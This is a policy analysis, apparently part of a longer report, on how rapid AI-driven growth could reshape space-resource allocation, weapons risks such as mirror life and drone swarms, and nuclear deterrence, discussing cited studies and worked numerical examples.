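| First come, first served | $640bn | $120bn | $40bn |
| Auction at $2bn a site, proceeds shared per person | $490bn | $130bn | $180bn |
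| Auction at $7bn a site, proceeds shared per person | $115bn | $155bn | $530bn |
| Equal rights per person | $490bn | $130bn | $180bn |
| Equal rights per state | $481bn | $91bn | $228bn |
| First come, with a 25% levy for a common fund | $490bn | $130bn | $180bn |
| Ten-year ban, then first come | $246bn | $147bn | $98bn |

National laws and safety zones today produce roughly a first-come, first-served system. The leader gets 80 of the sites because it can reach them first. The figures overstate every country's gains, because each country has a reason to spend more on arriving early, and a race could use up much of the profit.

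In an auction, the leader has to pay for its sites, and the price depends on who else can bid. Other countries can reach only 20 sites with their own rockets. To reach the other 80, they would have to hire the leader, which could charge so much that the sites were hardly worth buying. Bidding might then stop at $2 billion. If the leader had to carry other countries' equipment for little more than the cost of transport, they could bid almost as much as the leader, and the price might reach $7 billion, which would cut the leader's total by three-quarters.

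The leader can end up with as much under equal rights per person as in the cheap auction, although equal rights sound much fairer because it starts with only 5 sites. Other countries lack the rockets to use 75 of their sites. If the leader charges them $8 billion per site for transport that costs it $2 billion, it makes $6 billion on each site and they keep $2 billion. Counting its own sites, the leader then ends up with $490 billion. Charging $3 billion for transport would cut that to $115 billion, as in the expensive auction.

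Giving every state equal rights would change little for the leading state and mostly move money between the others. Each of 200 states would get 0.5%, whether it had one million people or one billion. A limited version of this rule already applies to satellites. The International Telecommunication Union generally gives priority for orbital positions to whoever files first, but since 1988 it has reserved some capacity for every member country. Rights can be worth something even to a country without rockets or satellites. Tonga, for example, filed for sixteen positions around 1990 and later rented out some of those it kept.

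A common fund can leave mining to whoever gets there first and tax the profits. A 25% levy takes $2 billion from each site, so it gives the same result as the cheap auction. But negotiators choose the levy's rate, while the auction price depends on competition between bidders. A company could try to avoid the levy by overstating its costs, so taxing the quantity it extracts might work better.

A temporary ban helps latecomers only if they use the time to catch up. The table assumes that launch shares shift to 50%, 30% and 20% over ten years, and discounts later profits by 5% a year. The delay costs the world almost $310 billion in present value, but everyone else's profits more than double. If launch shares stayed the same, every party would lose. Everyone else's share would have to rise from 5% to just over 8% for them to break even.

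In all of these cases except the ban, access to rockets affects the outcome at least as much as who holds the rights. A rule requiring a dominant launch provider to carry competitors' payloads at a regulated price could redistribute more than an agreement giving everyone an equal claim.

It is less clear who would agree to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that countries should prefer a guaranteed 20% of everything to a 20% chance of getting it all, if they make the deal before they know who will win. In the example, if neither the leader nor the rival knows which will come out ahead, each faces an even chance of $640 billion or $120 billion. A cautious government would rather have a certain $380 billion, so the two have a reason to deal with each other. Neither has the same reason to include everyone else. A pact between only the leader and the rival would resemble one of four futures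 that Yap and colleagues developed from a workshop, the Space Cartel, in which the rich and powerful dominate the use of space resources.

### Limits that start only if growth takes off

MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a limit that could be a ban, a requirement for UN approval or a widely accepted norm. It would apply once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's, though they suggest the start of an intelligence explosion as another possible trigger.

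#### Measuring the threshold

The choice of measure matters a lot. 80,000 Hours puts government space budgets at about $70 billion. Together with the private space industry's $300 billion, that is roughly a third of 1% of world output, so revenue would have to grow only about threefold relative to the rest of the economy to reach 1%. Most of that money comes from satellites that serve people on Earth, so a boom in satellite internet and orbital data centres could trigger limits on mining before any mining had begun. Self-copying factories on an asteroid, by contrast, might sell nothing for years and barely show up in the statistics.

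Energy use would be harder to disguise. One per cent of humanity's consumption is about 200 gigawatts, and a space industry using that much would have to radiate it as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. But this measure would also include data centres. SpaceX's planned Starmind constellation, at 175 gigawatts, would almost reach the threshold by itself. A limit on mining needs to be based on a measure of mining, such as the mass that machines process each year.

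Outsiders would find it even harder to confirm an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest marking its start at the point when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Only the AI companies have the data to show when that happens, and a company that wanted to avoid space limits would have reason to underreport AI's share of the work.

Current law provides few ways to check what states do in space. Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to report the nature, location and results of their activities, but only as far as is feasible and practicable. The International Institute of Space Law examines gaps and ambiguities in this duty in a paper for COPUOS (IISL 2026). Martinez adds that the UN's space office is short of staff and money and struggles even to keep its register of space objects up to date.

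#### Enforcing it

Yap and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which enforcement mechanisms were one of the few conditions that made international treaties work, and note that most treaties lack credible ones. Rules for space could be enforced at launch, because almost everything still leaves from a small number of sites, and a government can refuse a licence or close a site. That control stops working when the government itself wants to break the rule, or when the industry no longer needs supplies from Earth.

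In the example, the leader would gain $150 billion by refusing to pay the levy. Other countries could deter it by threatening larger trade losses, but they would have to act while the leader still depended on their markets and chips. A member of the Outer Space Treaty can also withdraw with a year's notice. If off-world industry doubled every year, it would be twice as large when the withdrawal took effect.

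If the limits apply only to claims made after the space economy reaches the 1% threshold, everyone will want to claim as much as possible beforehand. Negotiators could prevent this by stating from the start that the limits will cover earlier claims too. They would also have to decide who declares that the threshold has been reached. If COPUOS had to do it by consensus, the country with the most to lose could block the declaration.

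#### Missions beyond the Solar System

MacAskill and Moorhouse think their other proposal, broad international consent for missions to other stars, might be uncontroversial in a new treaty because hardly anyone is paying attention to the subject. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that governments care little about gains in the distant future, so they may give up those gains to show they are willing to cooperate, though it admits this may not hold in practice.

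The rule would be easy to accept for the same reason, but it would leave little room for error. A country that catches an illegal mine can still punish the operator or confiscate the product, but there may be no way to bring back a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. Inspectors would have to look for launchers and self-copying machines before anyone used them, and launching a small probe would take little energy. 80,000 Hours suggests requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth, so that people can change their plans later. This would work only with builders who wanted to comply, and it would give attackers a way to break into the missions' systems.

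"Broad consent" also needs a definition. If every state had to agree, any one of them could delay settlement indefinitely. But a simple majority of states could represent a small minority of the world's people.

### The case for property rights and for starting early

Some people would rather companies start mining under clear property rights than wait for a global agreement. Exploring an asteroid costs a lot, and a company is unlikely to pay for it if competitors can take whatever it finds. 80,000 Hours warns that if everyone had to share all resources, there would be little or no incentive to reach them. Clear rights could also prevent conflicts, because two firms that know the boundary between their claims have less reason to race for the same ice.

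These arguments support secure ownership of extracted material, but they don't require giving away the whole site for free or forever. Oil companies drill in the North Sea under licences that expire, and they pay heavy taxes on what they produce. A mining licence on the Moon could work the same way, with a fixed term, a duty to use the site and a levy that rises with the scale of extraction. It would protect a small pioneer much better than a first-come, first-served system in which the pioneer had to race a dominant launch provider.

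Waiting would deprive people alive today of whatever the resources could provide. But 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a few years or decades of delay matter little over the very long term, because galaxies last for billions of years, and that it is therefore more important to avoid a bad outcome than to start early.

### Whether national policy is easier to change

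People who want better rules may have more success with one government than with the 110 in COPUOS. The United States changed its law unilaterally in 2015, and the Artemis Accords gained more than 60 members in under six years, while COPUOS was still negotiating the wording of a draft. Small countries can have influence too. According to 80,000 Hours, Luxembourg intended its space resources law as a precedent for the rest of the world.

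National rules could also include several of the measures discussed above. The American authorities that license SpaceX could require it to carry competitors' cargo at a regulated price, and Congress could attach a levy to the ownership rights it granted in 2015. If other countries copied these rules, a treaty might eventually do little more than record existing practice. Yap and colleagues see rulemaking by small groups of countries as more flexible and better suited to experimentation than talks among all states, but they warn that the resulting rules can contradict each other and lack legitimacy.

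The main danger is that countries compete to offer the weakest rules. Shipowners already register vessels in countries with low taxes and light regulation, and a mining company could choose where to register in the same way. A levy imposed by a country that controls most launches would be harder to escape, because the company would still need a launch, but that country also has the least interest in sharing the proceeds.

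#### The East India Company comparison

A government may also find it hard to regulate a company it depends on. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper published by Cambridge's Bennett School, compares today's dominant space firms with the European East India Companies. States used those companies to project power into places they could not control themselves. The companies built up market power, took advantage of unclear laws and gradually began to act like governments. Rival states were reluctant to restrain the companies they each depended on, and reform tended to come only after a crisis, at a high cost.

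The English East India Company fits the pattern. It received its charter in 1600 and won the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. Parliament tightened its control in 1773, after the company nearly went bankrupt, and took over its rule of India in 1858, after a major rebellion.

The comparison with the East India Company is limited because the Company ruled millions of people and had its own army, whereas nobody lives on the asteroids and SpaceX launches from American soil with American permits. A space company could not seize the taxes of a conquered province, but it could decide who reaches a site and on what terms, and the example of the 100 sites shows how much that control could be worth. The US government also has a reason to be lenient with such a company as long as it fears falling behind China.

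The slow reform of the East India Company is a more worrying precedent than its conquests. Britain ended company rule only after a crisis, 93 years after the Bengal tax grant. Space industry could grow much faster than the company did, perhaps doubling every year, so if reform again has to wait for a crisis, the industry could be many times larger by the time governments act. This strengthens the case for attaching conditions to licences and government contracts now, while SpaceX still needs both.

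### Questions to answer before large-scale extraction

Lawyers could start by defining when extraction becomes appropriation. They could propose a test based on the share of a celestial body that one operator removes, and try it on cases ranging from a bucket of lunar soil to a whole asteroid. They could also work out whether a state that leaves the Outer Space Treaty may keep what it took while it was a member.

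Engineers can help set the size of safety zones. Cameras near a lunar landing site could record how far the exhaust throws dust, which would show whether an operator needs two kilometres or only two hundred metres. Negotiators would still have to decide how long a zone may last before it counts as occupation.

Economists could test the allocation rules in experiments where volunteers bid for sites while one participant controls most of the transport. The invented example uses an assumed launch price and fixed launch shares, but in an experiment economists could measure what a dominant carrier charges and whether a duty to carry competitors leads it to build fewer rockets. 80,000 Hours also lists flags of convenience as a research topic, and researchers could use shipping records to measure how quickly companies move when one country raises its standards.

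Statisticians could calculate each proposed threshold every year, starting now, using revenue, energy and the mass of material processed. If the three measures produce very different results while the industry is still small, governments can choose between them before any company stands to gain or lose billions of dollars from the choice.

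## New weapons that faster research could produce

A state could ignore any rules others had agreed for the Moon if it had a weapon that nobody else could counter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would significantly raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years, partly because it would produce such weapons. Their examples are new bioweapons, swarms of small drones, much larger nuclear arsenals and machines that assemble things atom by atom (atomically precise manufacturing).

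### Four kinds of novelty

A new technology may cause a kind of harm nobody has faced before. It may make a familiar harm cheap enough for people who previously could not afford to cause it, or let states that already have a weapon build far more of it. It may also be a defence, such as a missile shield, that makes attacking safer for its owner.

| What is new | Example | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
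| The harm | Mirror bacteria | Nobody has made one, and the case rests on known biology |
| The price | Engineered pathogens, small drones | Armies already use cheap drones in huge numbers, while the one large trial of AI help for laboratory novices found little effect |
| The quantity | Nuclear arsenals many times today's size | States could already build more warheads than they do |
| Who can safely attack | Missile defence | No country can stop a large nuclear attack |

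Atomically precise manufacturing could make the other weapons cheaper and more plentiful, and perhaps create new harms too. Nobody has built a general-purpose version. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that living cells already build proteins with molecular machinery. This shows that some version is possible, but engineers may still be unable to make one that builds whatever they like.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an engineered disease could have a lethality near 100%, far worse than the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of Europe's people. They cite a technical report on mirror bacteria, a different kind of organism, so the claim is weaker for engineered versions of ordinary germs. They also expect a technology explosion to reduce the money and expertise needed to make a bioweapon, a claim that is easier to test.

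The destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, as states invented and mass-produced nuclear weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if an industrial explosion made the world's industrial base orders of magnitude larger than it is today, nuclear arsenals could grow roughly in proportion. They think a full exchange with today's arsenals would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that an exchange with arsenals orders of magnitude bigger would be much more likely to cause one.

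Industry could support that many warheads, but arsenals have not grown in step with industry in the past. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the Cold War peak and has about 12,000 now, although its economy has more than doubled since. The United States and Russia made almost all the cuts, partly because extra warheads gained them little. China has been quickly expanding its much smaller arsenal in the 2020s, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have also been adding warheads, but their totals are still far below the Cold War peak. A state would need a strong reason to build many times more warheads than any state has today, and a rival's missile shield could be one.

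### Whether a drone for everyone would fit in a hangar

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that one big hangar could hold an insect-sized deadly drone for every person in the world, so someone might be able to build them quickly and in secret. In a footnote, they allow each drone a space of 4 × 4 × 2 centimetres, which they miscalculate as 16 cubic centimetres instead of 32. At the correct volume, ten billion drones would fill 320,000 cubic metres, but the hangar they chose holds about 260,000. Even one drone for each of the 8.3 billion people now alive would need about 266,000 cubic metres, with no gaps between them.

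A second hangar would solve that problem, so the error matters less than the flawed reasoning. Storage volume is weak evidence of military feasibility. By common estimates, factories already make more than ten billion rounds of small-arms ammunition a year. A year's output would easily fit in the same hangar, but owning it would not enable someone to shoot everyone on Earth.

Building 8.3 billion drones in a year would mean making about seven drones for every smartphone the world makes. Suppliers would notice orders for that many batteries and chips, unless the builder made every part in its own factories. The drones would also have to cross long distances, find their targets and get past any defenses. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a bumblebee-sized flying robot as proof that such machines exist, but that robot drew its power through a wire.

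A few million reliable drones might be enough to decide a war, and armies are much closer to having those than to having one for every person. Ukraine reported building around two million drones in 2024, most of them small and flown by human pilots.

### What happens when both sides build more

MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a drone swarm currently costs much less than protection against it, so the spread of drones may favour attackers. They cite *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which studies how the balance changes when attacker and defender both invest more. In several kinds of conflict, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this growth in investment to help attackers at first and defenders later.

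Their model of hacking shows why. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. The attacker can then expect A × (10 − D)/10 usable flaws:

- If each side finds one, the attacker has 0.9.
- If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5.
- If each finds nine, the attacker is back to 0.9.
- If each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

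An invasion works in a similar way. A small army leaves gaps along its border, and the invader can concentrate on one of them. When both armies are large enough, the defender can fill the whole front.

This reversal happens if the defender can hold any point it covers fully and can eventually cover every point, but has gaps the attacker can exploit until then. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship defending itself with missiles could ever cover every path, because its own missiles would get in each other's way. If the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through at any scale. That is 25 out of 100 or 250 out of 1,000, so the ship is worse off in the larger battle even though it has kept up with the attacker's spending.

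Drones might behave more like armies. Defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so enough of them might fill the airspace. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "plausible but far from certain". Their paper therefore supports an early advantage for attackers but leaves open what happens as swarms grow. Ukraine now brings down some attack drones with cheap interceptor drones, which suggests that defenders can at least compete on price.

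These examples assume that both sides grow at the same pace, which is doubtful in an intelligence explosion. If the attacker finds all ten flaws while the defender finds only one, the attacker can still exploit the other nine. Defenders who expect to benefit from scale must also survive until they reach it.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work. Although a disease spreads by itself, a defence can have gaps and still work, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three, blocking a little over two-thirds of transmission is enough. Cleaner indoor air and stockpiled masks are therefore useful even if they never reach everyone. Bacteria that could also live in soil, water and wild animals would be much harder to contain, because there would be far too many places to protect.

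A shift towards attack may not always make the world worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do best when defence is very strong. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has much advantage, because they pay for large arsenals and still fight large wars. When attack is very strong, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. But even a short war with weapons of mass destruction could kill millions.

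### Bostrom's urn of inventions

Some weapons would be dangerous regardless of the balance between armies, because a few people could use them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

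Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes. States can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

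Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Easy nukes (Type-1).** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. A cheap, highly lethal pathogen would belong here.
- **Safe first strike (Type-2a).** Powerful states can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so. An effective missile shield could create that incentive.
- **Worse global warming (Type-2b).** Very many people each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the combined effect is devastating. Waste heat from unlimited fusion power would be an example.
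- **Surprising strangelets (Type-0).** A technology has a hidden danger that its inventors discover too late. The name refers to a hypothetical accident in a particle accelerator. Biologists who built a mirror bacterium without knowing the risk could cause a similar disaster.

Bostrom illustrates the first type by imagining that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, and he attributes this difficulty to luck.

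He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. It is also very hard to test because it sets no date, so another safe century would not refute it. A comment in a forum discussion of the paper, also titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, adds that each invention changes how dangerous later ones would be. For example, medical advances over the past century have made a human-caused pandemic less dangerous.

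The order of inventions therefore matters, and so does the time between a threat and its defence. Suppose that a dangerous invention appears once a decade, that researchers take ten years to find a defence and that governments take five more to install it. Each invention leaves the world exposed for 15 years, so on average the world faces 1.5 threats without a working defence. If research becomes ten times faster but installation doesn't, a dangerous invention appears every year and each leaves the world exposed for six years, so the average rises to six.

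This supports MacAskill and Moorhouse on yearly risk. But ten such inventions would cause 60 danger-years of exposure instead of 150, so total risk might fall, though only if governments could handle six emergencies at once. If the overload lengthened installation from five years to fourteen, total exposure would again be 150 danger-years, but over a much shorter period.

Bostrom thinks only worldwide, real-time surveillance would give civilisation a general ability to cope with technologies that make mass destruction easy. Such a system could also help a dictator stay in power forever. For biology, he suggests narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

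### How much AI helps laboratory novices

Biology is the field where people worry most that AI will spread dangerous skills, and AI models do very well on written biology tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether those scores translate into practical ability. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that simulate work with potential for misuse. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of the time, with the models' usual safety filters removed.

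Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues chose to analyze all the tasks together, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also got further on most of the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

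Before the trial, experts and forecasters had predicted that many more people would complete the sequence, 27% of those with AI and 12% of those without it. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores exaggerated what mid-2025 models could do for beginners. It is weaker evidence about 2026 models or more skilled users, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be further obstacles for a real novice. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

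In June 2026 Anthropic reported, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, that its model Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

This is consistent with the trial, since an expert team can spot an AI's mistakes and a beginner often can't. It suggests that AI may help skilled groups cause harm before it helps lone amateurs. Anthropic set its own threshold, and finding that a model is below it doesn't show how far below. Together, the trial and the company's assessment suggest that AI has begun to make an old harm easier for some people to cause, but neither shows that AI has produced a new one.

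### Mirror life: a warning before the capability

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have both reversed. Immune systems, natural predators and most medicines work partly by matching the shapes of molecules, so a mirror bacterium might evade all three.

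In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms, and published a 299-page technical report with the evidence. Many of them worked on synthetic biology or mirror molecules. Several had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds after their own analysis, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

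The scientists established that a catastrophe was plausible, but they couldn't show it was certain, because nobody has observed a mirror bacterium. Such a bacterium would start at a disadvantage, since nature contains fewer nutrients it could use. British science advisers noted that its reversed structure could also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells, according to kz24.news's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* (2026). The argument for stopping is that a mistake might be irreversible, while little would be lost by giving up mirror organisms. Scientists can still make individual mirror molecules, which are useful in drugs and considered low-risk by the UN's science advisers, according to UNU's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology*.

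The warning spread quickly among scientists. Participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference, the Spirit of Asilomar, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it posed no severe risk. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady said he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed.

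In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, because regulating the underlying technologies would need more discussion. There is some precedent for voluntary restraint turning into policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes how American rules on research that makes pathogens more dangerous followed a voluntary pause by scientists.

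In 2026, the US National Academies published the proceedings of a workshop, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), and experts debated mirror life at the World Health Organization in Geneva, as GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) records. That July, the research organisation RAND published a US strategy to stop anyone in the world from creating mirror life. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND advises working with China and other scientific powers from the start, since an alliance that excluded them could provoke a race.

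Governments did much less. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, published the same day as RAND's strategy, that governments had not yet set out policy responses. After more than a year and a half of work, there was a fairly strong norm among scientists but no binding ban.

That is still an achievement, but mirror life is an unusually easy case for restraint. Few laboratories could make progress towards it, no army depends on it, and a state that released it would probably endanger its own people. By contrast, a country that gave up drones or missile defence could lose a war as a result.

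In 2024 the scientists thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments. If AI sped up the necessary research tenfold, though, ten years of work would take one. The need for laboratory experiments would probably reduce that speedup, but a ban that took even five years to negotiate could still come too late.

### Forecasting weapons without advertising them

People can't prepare for a weapon that nobody has told them about, but a warning also reaches those who might want to build it. Bostrom describes how the physicist Leo Szilard faced this problem in the 1930s, after he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard would struggle to persuade other physicists not to publish without explaining his reasons, but explaining them would spread the idea. He and Albert Einstein eventually warned President Roosevelt, whose government went on to build the atomic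 bomb.

Warnings about a weapon can give terrorists, as well as governments, the idea of pursuing it. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly said they were easy to make.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes a map of possible technologies that would identify the dangerous ones in advance. Funders could use it to steer research away from those technologies or to pay for defences first. But a detailed public map would also spare attackers from having to search for dangerous technologies themselves.

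RAND favours openness about mirror life, arguing that the materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work and that secrecy would make rivals suspicious. It acknowledges that someone might pursue mirror life believing it would make a controllable weapon, so publicity carries some risk. The benefit is probably greater in this case. Some laboratories had already announced the goal, so the warning revealed little, and anyone who wanted to build a mirror bacterium would still face years of difficult work. The scientists who most needed persuading also could not have changed their plans without hearing the reasons.

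The same reasoning would favour silence about a weapon that was cheap, easy to build and not yet widely known, because publishing the idea would remove the main obstacle to building it. Forecasters can often avoid choosing between publication and silence by describing what defenders lack instead of what attackers could make. A hospital can stock masks without knowing which pathogen might escape, and a city can improve its ventilation without a list of possible attacks.

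AI makes this judgement harder. A vague hint in a public report becomes more dangerous if a model can work out the missing steps. But if the same model could suggest the idea to anyone who asked, withholding it would gain little time and deprive defenders of a warning. Forecasters could check which situation they are in by having a trusted group test what current models reveal, without publishing the answers. The laboratory trial offers a precedent for such outside review, because Hong and colleagues consulted an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks of publishing the results and then authorised publication.

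## How new military technology could undermine nuclear deterrence

Some technologies could make a catastrophe more likely without directly harming anyone. For example, a sensor that locates submarines might let one nuclear power attack another without fearing retaliation.

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither gains by striking first. Neither side has to launch at the first alarm, because enough of its weapons will survive. The largest nuclear powers spread their warheads among submarines, hardened silos, mobile launchers and bombers, so that no single kind of attack can destroy them all.

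In the early 1960s Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general, spent most of a year comparing ways to limit the damage from a Soviet attack, including interceptors and fallout shelters. His study, described in his book *Thinking About America's Defense*, concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such programme with a larger attack, which would cost less than the defences. American policy then put more emphasis on a secure second strike.

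### How many warheads would arrive

Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads, about as many as the Pentagon expects China to have by the end of the decade (Ozimek 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*). If a surprise attack destroys 80% of them, 200 are left to retaliate with. Ignoring misfires, the number that reach their targets is 1,000 × (1 − share destroyed) × (1 − share intercepted).

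| Share destroyed by the first strike | No defence | Defence stops 90% | Defence stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| 80% | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 95% | 50 | 5 | 0.5 on average |

People have disagreed about how many nuclear weapons are enough to deter an attack. By 1968 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted forces that could kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry even after a surprise attack on the United States. A year later McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser, argued that any leader would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. For many years China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the whole of the United States, which suggests its leaders were closer to Bundy's view.

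An attacker would also have to trust the percentages. If both are ten percentage points too high, so that the strike destroys 70% and the defence stops 89%, 33 warheads arrive instead of 2. The error could be much larger, because one flaw can affect every interception. Suppose there is a 10% chance that decoys fool the sensors and the defence stops only half the warheads. The attacker then has a one-in-ten chance of suffering 100 nuclear explosions, even though the average across both outcomes is about 12.

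Testing would leave much of this doubt in place. To be 95% confident that an interceptor works at least 99% of the time, engineers would need about 300 successful tests in a row. They would also have to guess which decoys the enemy had kept secret, and they could not rehearse the first strike at full scale.

A country that fears an attack can't assume that its rival's defence will fail. To land 200 warheads after losing 80% to a first strike and 99% of the rest to a shield, it would need 100,000. It would more likely hide its weapons better, or prepare to launch them as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. Uncertainty about whether the defence would work can therefore deter the stronger side while still frightening the weaker one into a dangerous posture.

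### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly detect submarines by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI could lead to a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide, and could pinpoint mobile launchers on land. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the blogger Pimpale, argues that an attacker might have only a handful of submarines left to find, because it would already know where the rest of its target's nuclear forces were.

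A first strike that missed even one nuclear-armed submarine would be disastrous for the attacker. A single Russian submarine could launch 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. If five such submarines are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each, there is a 41% chance that at least one survives. Even at 99%, that chance is about 5%.

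The attacker also has to track every submarine until its own weapons arrive. Half an hour after the attacker loses contact, a submarine moving at 9 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 64 square kilometres. After ten hours, the area is about 25,000 square kilometres. Fleets of underwater drones might follow submarines continuously, but the defender could respond with escorts, decoys and noise. On land, the defender could use tunnels and dummy launchers.

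Building such fleets would take time, even if AI designed the drones in a day. The US Navy began planning its Columbia-class missile submarines in the late 2000s and has scheduled the first patrol for around 2030. Jim Mitre of RAND told a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that in military history the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

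Slow procurement is less reassuring if robots can build factories and ships much faster than people do. It also does little to delay better software for sensors already in place. A navy that learned to pick out submarines in its existing recordings would have to build far less new equipment, and its rivals might not notice.

### Intercepting the missiles that survive

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield, now called Golden Dome, against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, the first stage is due by 2028 and will rely largely on systems the military already owns. It is meant only to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, which would aim to kill US leaders before they could order a response. A second stage, planned for 2035, would add technology that is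 not ready yet.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, expects it to cost $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that did everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump* reports that the orbital interceptors alone could cost more than $700 billion, and that Guetlein won't go ahead with them unless the cost is acceptable. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have questioned whether the country needs the shield.

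According to War on the Rocks, missile defence has no prospect of stopping a major Russian or Chinese attack for the foreseeable future. The United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seventy years without showing that any system can intercept even one missile in the conditions of a nuclear attack. An enemy could fire many missiles at once and surround its warheads with decoys. If each of 200 warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, a defender firing two interceptors at every object would need 4,000 interceptors.

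An industrial explosion could make 4,000 interceptors affordable, but it could also make missiles and decoys cheaper. Kent's comparison would still apply, so the attacker could keep up as long as another warhead cost less than the means to stop it. The defender would gain if its industry grew and the attacker's did not, or if AI could reliably tell warheads from decoys.

Even a small missile defence can alarm a rival, because it could stop a larger share of the rival's warheads after a first strike had destroyed most of them. Interceptors that could stop 50 warheads would make little difference to an attack with 1,000, but they would stop a quarter of the 200 that survived the first strike in the example, and all of them if only 50 survived. This was part of the reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. The United States withdrew from the treaty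 in 2002.

### Disrupting command systems

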